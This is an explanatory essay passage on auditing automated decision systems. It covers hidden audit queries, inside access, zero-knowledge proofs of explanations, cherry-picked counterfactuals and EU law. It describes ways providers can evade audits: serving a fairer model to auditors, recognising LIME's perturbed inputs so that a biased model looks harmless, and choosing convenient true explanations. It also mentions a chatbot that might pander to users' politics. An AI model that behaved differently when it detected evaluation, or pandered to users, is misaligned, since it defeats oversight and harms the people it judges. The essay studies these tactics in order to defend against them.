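Suppose an auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and tolerates a demographic parity gap of 0.1. The provider's model has a gap of 0.11. Each changed answer moves one group's acceptance rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changes are enough to hide the excess of 0.01. In general, the provider needs at least

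*m* = (gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group,

rounded up.

The auditor can include some check questions, which are cases where she already knows what the provider really decides, perhaps because she has submitted them through its public interface. If the provider changes one of those answers, she catches it. With *k* check questions among *n* queries, her chance of catching the provider is

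1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ,

where *q* is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check question. With *m* = 2, *n* = 400, *q* = 0.8 and five check questions, this is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. To have an even chance, she would need 173 check questions, more than two-fifths of the audit.

The proposed protocol, called R²esPIR, makes the provider change more answers. It works as follows.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases, such as 2,000 applications.
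2. The provider runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, which lets her detect any later alterations.
3. The auditor picks 400 cases at random and looks up their answers using private information retrieval. She encrypts the position of the answer she wants, the provider combines her encrypted request with the whole table, and she decrypts the result. The provider never learns which answer she read.
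4. She measures the gap in her 400 answers.

The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which protects the provider's trade secrets. The cryptography is also fast. A lookup in a one-gibibyte table took about 0.12 seconds.

The provider now has to reduce the gap across all 2,000 cases instead of making two well-placed changes. It also has to reduce the gap by more than the excess, because a random sample may have a larger gap than the full set. If about half the applicants are accepted, a normal approximation that is not in the paper suggests that the provider needs about 84 changes for a 95% chance of passing. Five check questions would then have about a 16% chance of catching the provider, compared with 2% when it knew the queries.

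Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for models trained on three datasets. In each case, the provider tried to hide half of its gap and wanted an 80% chance of passing. The table shows four of their seven comparisons, each with 50 check questions.

| Data and groups compared | Smaller group's share | Original gap | Caught, queries known | Caught, queries hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
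| Florida reoffending, race | 34% | 0.164 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Florida reoffending, gender | 19% | 0.148 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card default, gender | 40% | 0.028 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 8% | 0.008 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the queries often roughly doubled the detection rate. With five check questions, for example, it rose from 10.7% to 20.5% for race in the Florida data. But much of this increase comes from how the researchers estimated the number of changed answers. Their theorem gives a number that is enough for the provider to pass with the chosen probability, but more than the minimum needed. In all seven comparisons, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so they assumed that the provider would remove its entire gap instead of half. That doubles the share of changed answers, which roughly doubles the detection rate when it is low.

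A provider willing to accept a smaller safety margin could make fewer changes. For race in the Florida data, the same normal approximation gives about 94 changes, compared with 156 in the paper. Five check questions would then catch the provider about 13% of the time, only slightly more often than when it knew the queries. Hidden queries help because the provider is unsure what the auditor's sample will look like. In this experiment she read half of the table, which reduced that uncertainty.

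The method can do badly when one group is small. In the Twitter data, the smaller group made up about 8% of the posts, so each changed answer had a large effect on that group's rate. The gap between the groups' rates was also tiny to begin with. The provider therefore needed to change only 26 of 36,450 answers to hide it. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling the groups more evenly.

A provider can also answer the whole table with a fairer model that it never uses on customers. Hiding the queries doesn't prevent this, so the auditor has to rely on her check questions. The paper suggests that she could get their answers through crowdsourcing, but crowdsourced labels would poorly predict the provider's actual decisions on difficult cases. The Florida models, for instance, were right only about two-thirds of the time, so even an honest provider would contradict many correct labels. Decisions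 collected from the public interface would work better, so an auditor who hides her queries still needs the kind of second source that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe.

Auditors facing a clean-up like Meta's would gain more from hiding their queries than from cross-checking. If Meta had not known which keywords the regulators would use, it would have had to remove scams under many more keywords to produce clean results.

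Private labels, user-side data and hidden queries all give the auditor something the provider can't control or anticipate. But they test only decisions. A club could pass all these checks by treating inspectors exactly like its other guests, and still turn away a 62-year-old because of her age and tell her it doesn't let in disguised people.

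## Do inside access or cryptographic proofs make explanations trustworthy?

If a provider treats inspectors like its other users but lies about its reasons, someone has to examine how it produces its explanations. Le Merrer and Trédan told AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that inspectors should do at least part of this work on the provider's premises. They compared it to restaurant hygiene checks. Inspectors can't judge a kitchen from the dishes alone, so they go in, measure the fridge temperature and look for rodents. AlgorithmWatch's reporter added the example of Volkswagen, which programmed some of its cars to behave differently during pollution tests than on the road.

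### What inspectors can learn inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for two kinds of inside access. White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the provider's documents, code, training data and internal test results.

Access to code may matter most for the bouncer problem, because an inspector who reads the explanation code could find the step that removes the forbidden features, which no query would show her directly. Internal test reports can also show what a provider knew about a problem and what it did next.

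How much an auditor can learn from the weights depends on the model. Anyone can read the age test in the nightclub's decision tree, but a neural network may spread the influence of age over thousands of weights. Access to the network's internals can still help, as Casper and colleagues show with the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If an auditor only asks the chatbot questions and finds no pandering, she has weak evidence that it doesn't pander. She has better evidence if she trains a classifier on the chatbot's internal activity and it can't tell conservative users from liberal ones.

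The same test could look for traces of a loan applicant's age. Those traces would be harder to interpret, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect. White-box access also gives the auditor gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect the output. She can use them to guide her search for failures, such as incoherent pairs, instead of searching at random.

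Providers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They suggest interfaces that run an auditor's analyses without letting her copy the model's weights, or secure rooms at the provider's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites on similar terms.

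### Black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, come closer to Google's position but don't share its conclusion. They argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model, because only the trained model shows how the system behaves. The training data, the training procedure, and the model's architecture without its weights can't show this, since each is compatible with many different models.

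They still see value in that information. Around 2017, Facebook's feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public only learned this from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed Facebook to justify or drop the weighting.

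The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that queries are useful but sometimes insufficient. Cen and Alur give more weight to cost and confidentiality, and they count it as an advantage that an auditor can reuse a black-box test when the provider changes its model.

Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice. They contrast this with audits of human hiring, where staff who take part can pretend to be fairer than they are. But the guarantee holds only for the model that answers the auditor. If a provider connects a fairer model to its audit API, the results will not show how the deployed model behaves. Cen and Alur's own list of open problems includes making sure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

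White-box access has the same weakness. A provider can let inspectors study every weight of a model that ignores age while another model, which is easy to store, handles the customers. Deployment records may help, but the provider keeps those too.

### Proving where an explanation came from

A provider can use cryptography to prove that the model in use is the one that was inspected. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the provider can't later pass off different weights as the ones behind it. With each decision, the provider sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this lets customers check that they are getting the model an auditor certified, but warns that a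 model proved to pass on test data the provider already knew may still fail on new data.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to explanations in *ExpProof*. Two of them had worked on XAudit, which checked explanations through repeated queries. Customers don't need to make those queries with ExpProof. The provider commits to its weights once, before any customers arrive. The model's architecture is public, and so are LIME's settings unless the provider commits to those as well. Each request then works as follows.

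1. The customer sends her details and a random number. The provider combines her number with a secret one it has already committed to, and uses the result to generate altered copies of her profile. Neither side can pick convenient copies.
2. The provider runs the committed model on her profile and on every copy.
3. It fits LIME's simple model, here a weighted sum of the features, to the results.
4. It sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that it followed the procedure with the committed weights.

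In step 3, the provider looks for the feature weights *w* that minimise

Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − *w*·zᵢ)² + ‖*w*‖₁.

Here f(zᵢ) is the real model's decision on copy zᵢ, and πᵢ gives more influence to copies that resemble the customer. The last term penalizes fits that use many features. In the experiments, the explanation was the five features with the largest weights.

Solving this problem inside a zero-knowledge proof would be slow, so the provider proves only that its solution is close to the best possible. A related calculation, the dual problem, gives a floor that no choice of *w* can get below. If the provider's result is within a small distance ε of this floor, it is also within ε of the best possible result.

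The researchers tested this on three datasets, including German Credit, with 300 altered copies per explanation. For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate on the provider's 64-processor server and 0.12 seconds to check, and its size was about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first searches for the nearest profile with the opposite decision, so that the explanation describes the point where the outcome changes, took nearly five minutes. These networks have fewer than a thousand weights each, so the results are little guide to proof times and sizes for large models.

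The proof blocks the third step of the public relations attack, in which the provider runs its explanation tool on a surrogate, because the tool now has to run on the model that made the decision. A club could commit to the surrogate instead, but would then have to admit guests by the surrogate's rules, which ignore age.

The proofs work only if all customers check them against the same published commitment. Otherwise the bank could commit to a different model for each customer. The proofs also cover only the computation, so a bank employee could still overrule the model afterwards.

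### A valid proof of a misleading explanation

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could train the committed model itself to be biased yet produce innocent-looking explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) had shown how to build such a model in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*.

Their method exploits the altered copies that LIME relies on. Changing features at random produces odd combinations, and a model can learn to tell these from real people. The attacker combines a biased model f with a harmless one, ψ:

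e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real customers get the biased decisions. Most of LIME's test cases are artificial and get harmless decisions, so its explanation describes the harmless behavior. Unlike the public relations attack, this attack uses one model throughout, so the explanation tool runs on the model that made the decision, as ExpProof requires.

Slack and colleagues combined crude, biased models with harmless ones. The biased models judged Florida defendants and US communities only by race, and German loan applicants only by gender. On the first two datasets, the harmless model used an invented feature unrelated to race, which LIME ranked first in every test case. For the loan applicants, the harmless model used loan payments relative to income, which LIME ranked first in 91% of cases. The combined models still made the same decisions as the biased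 ones on every real case set aside for testing.

SHAP, another common method, divides the credit for a decision among the features and was harder to fool. When the harmless model used one feature, the attack stopped race or gender from ranking first in 84% to 100% of cases, but the combined models then departed from the biased decisions in 9% to 25% of cases.

It isn't clear how well this attack would work against ExpProof. Slack and colleagues generated LIME's copies by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1, while ExpProof's experiments used 0.2 or a similarly narrow range. Copies closer to a real customer should be harder to recognise. The public architecture might also reveal a detector added to the model, although a neural network could learn the same behaviour in training. The proof doesn't rule the attack out, and Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the provider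 trained the model, which they leave to other work.

Paired tests on realistic profiles can still expose such a model, because the attack needs it to stay biased on them.

### Choosing among true explanations

A provider may not need to build a deceptive model to mislead an auditor. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. Explanation methods measure different things. LIME measures how the decision varies for inputs similar to one person's, SHAP compares that person with a reference group, and a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the outcome. All three can be accurate and still identify different features.

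This leaves the provider free to choose the method, the settings, the reference group and the model. In one of the paper's experiments, two models agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes patients, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On German Credit, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant. ExpProof lets the provider make its own choices, then makes it stick to them.

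Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions herself. This is sound advice for finding discrimination, since the provider has no interest in pointing it out. They also call explanations "useless" once she has query access, but XAudit showed that honest explanations can save her many queries. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next time also needs an explanation, and a true one will help her even if the bank could have given a different one.

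In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied whether an auditor could catch a provider cherry-picking. They define this as giving an explanation that the provider's own ranking rule doesn't put first.

In their example, a bank rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. It would have accepted an otherwise identical man who earned €28,000, or a woman of 31 who earned €26,000 in a permanent job. Both alternatives truthfully explain the rejection, but the first changes two features and the second changes three, so a bank that promises the fewest changes has to mention gender. If the bank sees both explanations before announcing its rule, it can choose a different but also reasonable one, ranking explanations by overall distance with each feature rescaled. The distances are 1.044 for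 the first and 1.025 for the second, so the bank can then give the second explanation and leave out gender.

The researchers then gave an imaginary auditor different amounts of information about a model trained on census data. She could rerun the declared procedure if she had the code, the model and the random seeds. The provider said it preferred explanations with few changes but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. None of the first ten explanations broke the declared rule, but eight of the first 100 did. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten cases at random would miss the deception about 43% of the time.

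Without the random seeds, an auditor has to allow for random variation between runs. The team compared 100 pairs of runs, one free to change any feature and the other barred from changing the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better by that measure. An auditor who has only the explanations can rarely detect cherry-picking, unless she knows that the model is too simple to have produced them.

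Even when every rerun matches, the auditor learns only that the declared procedure could have produced the explanations, not what else the provider tried and left out. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and industries agree on standard procedures, and that rules determine the random seeds. ExpProof already does something similar for LIME by using a random number from the customer, which stops the provider from rerunning the method until it likes the answer. But a provider could still try several methods on past customers and commit to the one whose explanations rarely mention gender.

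### What people and inspectors can demand

EU law gives individuals a right to true explanations but few means of checking them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU Court of Justice would have to settle what that phrase meant.

The court did so in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

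An invented explanation would not meet that standard, because it doesn't describe what the company did. But the customer can't tell whether the explanation is invented. The court also suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. That is a counterfactual explanation, and it lets the company choose a convenient one.

Article 86 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role certain high-risk systems played in decisions about them. It doesn't entitle them to examine the systems.

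Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and request access to them through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. A bank's credit model instead falls under Article 74, which gives national authorities access to a high-risk system's documents and data, and to its source code if other checks prove insufficient.

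The Digital Services Act covers the platforms whose ad explanations were the original example. Cen and Alur note that it requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits every year. It also lets the Commission enter a platform's premises and demand access to its algorithms and explanations of how they work. An inspector can therefore ask to see the system that wrote an ad explanation, which a user who clicks "Why am I seeing this ad?" cannot do.
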